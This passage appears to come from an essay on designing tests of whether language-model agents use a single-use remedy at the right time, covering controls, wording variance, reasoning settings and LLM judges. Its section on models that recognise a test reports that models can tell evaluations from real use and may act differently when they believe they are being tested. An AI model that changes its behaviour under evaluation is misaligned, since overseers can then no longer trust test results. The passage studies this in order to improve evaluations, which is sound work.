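Suppose one model has an H of 90% and an F of 40%, and another has an H of 60% and an F of 10%. Both have an ability of 1.53, but the first hoards, with a leaning of −0.51, and the second acts too soon, with a leaning of 0.51. Telling both to be careful with the remedy would probably help the second and harm the first. In Liu and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar abilities, at 1.78 and 1.73, but their leanings were 0.47 and 0.01.

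### Controls

A model may do well on the die problem because it has seen similar puzzles, or badly because it tends to avoid acting. The tester can learn more by presenting the same problem as a story. Suppose an agent manages a bank account that will be charged six more fees this year, each equally likely to be $10, $20, $30, $40, $50 or $60. The bank will refund one of them, and the agent sees each fee before deciding whether to have it refunded. The right choices are the same as for the die, with every value multiplied by ten.

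Different versions of this story separate the possible causes of a mistake:

| Version | What the agent should do | What a mistake suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refunds any number of fees | Claim every refund | Reluctance to act |
| The prompt states the limit and what an unused refund is worth | Compare that value with the fee | Failure to act on what it knows |
| The prompt states only the limit | Calculate the value of saving | Failure to plan ahead |
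| The limit appears only in the bank's terms, which the agent can open | Read the terms before claiming | Failure to check the rules |

The repeatable version serves the same purpose as Zhang's harmless-reading rule. An agent that can have only one refund is right to decline $30 in the first month, but if it also declines when refunds are unlimited, it isn't saving the refund for later. In the last version, the tester should record separately whether the agent read the terms, since it may calculate perfectly without reading them. The agent must also be able to find the terms, or the test would penalise it for not knowing something it had no way to learn.

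The prompt should not tell the model when to use its remedies. *AgenticSTS* (2026), a testbed in which language models play a card game with single-use potions, includes advice to save some potions for major fights and calls dying with full potions "the worst outcome". An agent that follows this advice may play well, but its choices don't show whether it would have worked out the timing by itself.

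Changing the deadline tests whether a model has learned more than a habit of saving. The agent should save the remedy if a $30 fee comes up in the first month, but use it if the same fee comes up in the last. The test should pair these cases, which differ in one detail, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. Such pairs also make using the remedy the right choice often enough to reveal hoarding.

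Small changes to the numbers can reveal that a model has memorised the usual answer. For example, a 10% chance of losing the remedy between rolls lowers the first threshold from 6 to 5. With no chance of loss but the skewed die, whose faces go up to 32, the remedy is worth using on the second-highest face only from the fourth roll, instead of from the second.

The test should cover several domains, such as bank fees, coursework extensions and potions in a game. Wang and colleagues, who trained SpireZero, mention that language-model agents playing the original *Slay the Spire* heal far more often than strong players do. The agents could be cautious in general or could misunderstand that game, and results from one game aren't enough to tell which.

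The die game never requires the agent to wait for information about the present problem. To test whether an agent waits when it should, a tester can reuse the earlier choice between using a remedy now, when it might gain either 100 or 20, and waiting a week to find out which. If the remedy has a 90% chance of lasting the week, using it immediately has a regret of 7.5. If the chance is 75%, waiting has a regret of 3.75. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) contains another problem with an exact solution, in which an agent must find the box that holds a prize. It can guess immediately, or check a box first and get a smaller reward because of the delay. With two equally likely boxes, checking is better if more than half of the reward remains after the delay.

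### Wording, settings and repeated runs

Testing a model with a single wording is not enough, because Zhang's paraphrase changed one model's rate of harmful reads by 21 percentage points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a larger effect in an older model, Llama 2 13B, whose accuracy varied by up to 76 points with the prompt's formatting. It recommends that researchers publish the exact prompt, the model's settings, the order of the questions, the number of wordings and how they combined the results.

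*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) points out that rewording questions can change individual answers even when the average hardly moves. Individual answers matter for a one-time remedy because the holder will act on only one of them. A tester should therefore report both a model's average regret and how often it gives the same advice about the same situation.

Answers can also vary when the prompt stays the same. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on their benchmark three times. Its overall score moved by only 2.5 points, but its result changed on 19.8% of the pairs.

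A model's choice can also depend on how much it reasons. In one decision from *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model had to accept or reject a sample that was almost certainly good. Accepting was worth 0.9996 and rejecting was worth slightly less than zero. The model rejected the sample with reasoning turned off and accepted it with a little reasoning, so testing only one of these settings would have been misleading.

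Asking about each of the 36 situations 20 times in every combination of five stories and three wordings would take 10,800 short questions per model. That should be affordable, since all of Zhang's episodes together cost $68. Repeating questions doesn't make up for having too few stories, so a die test should calculate uncertainty from the variation between stories, as Zhang did.

### Models that recognise a test

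A die game can show whether a model is able to choose the right time to use a remedy, but not whether it would do so for a real customer. The game is obviously not real work, so the model may recognise it as a test. It may then take more care than usual, or it may use the remedy carelessly because nothing real is at stake.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, chosen at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The models were asked directly, so these figures measure how well they can recognise tests, not how often they consider the question unprompted during a task. The records of real use came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic.

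It is unclear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

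A tester can present the same decision about a one-time remedy, with the same numbers, as both an obvious puzzle and a realistic office task with old emails, irrelevant requests and a plausible account history. If a model calculates well in the puzzle but uses its only refund on the first small fee in the office task, arithmetic is probably not the problem. The tester can then show the model the record of the office task and ask whether it looks like a test. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how often models recognize a benchmark's tasks as tests alongside its results.

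### Real cases without an exact answer

A tester can check whether a model's advice changes in the right direction, even though nobody can calculate the exact value of saving a last appeal or a bankruptcy discharge. If a student's appeal expires tonight instead of in six months, all else equal, the model should be at least as willing to recommend using it. If the student is likely to face a more serious dispute later that the same appeal would cover, the model should be less willing. A model that fails these checks is making a mistake whatever the right threshold for using the remedy is, but a model that passes might still set that threshold much too high or too low.

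Some cases have a clear answer even when the odds are uncertain. Suppose a bank's fees average $15 and never exceed $40, and discounting and persistence together give a factor of 0.9. The threshold for claiming the year's only refund must lie between $13.50 and $36. The tester can score the model on fees outside that range. Fees inside it can be left out, or the tester can ask several experts about them and report how far the experts disagree.

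A tester can also hide the later need from the agent until it arises. Lin and colleagues suggest doing this with agents that keep notes, by revealing a new objective only after the agent has decided what to write down. Similarly, a simulated customer could complain about a $5 fee in March and then a $40 fee in August. A realistic share of the simulated years should have no second fee. If a larger fee always came later, an agent that saved the refund every time would seem to choose well.

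If a language model judges the advice, the instructions it is given can affect the result. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared eight sets of instructions for a GPT-4.1 judge on 496 prompts. Only 162 prompts got the same verdict under all eight, although most of the changes were to or from a tie. The choice of judge also matters. When Liu and colleagues had two other models judge Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies, each agreed with GPT-5.4 more than 92% of the time, but Gemini's score on the pairs still ranged from 55.1% to 64.2%, depending on the judge. Testers who rely on judges should therefore use several and publish the range. They should never rely on a judge to determine whether the agent used the remedy, because the log of tool calls shows this.
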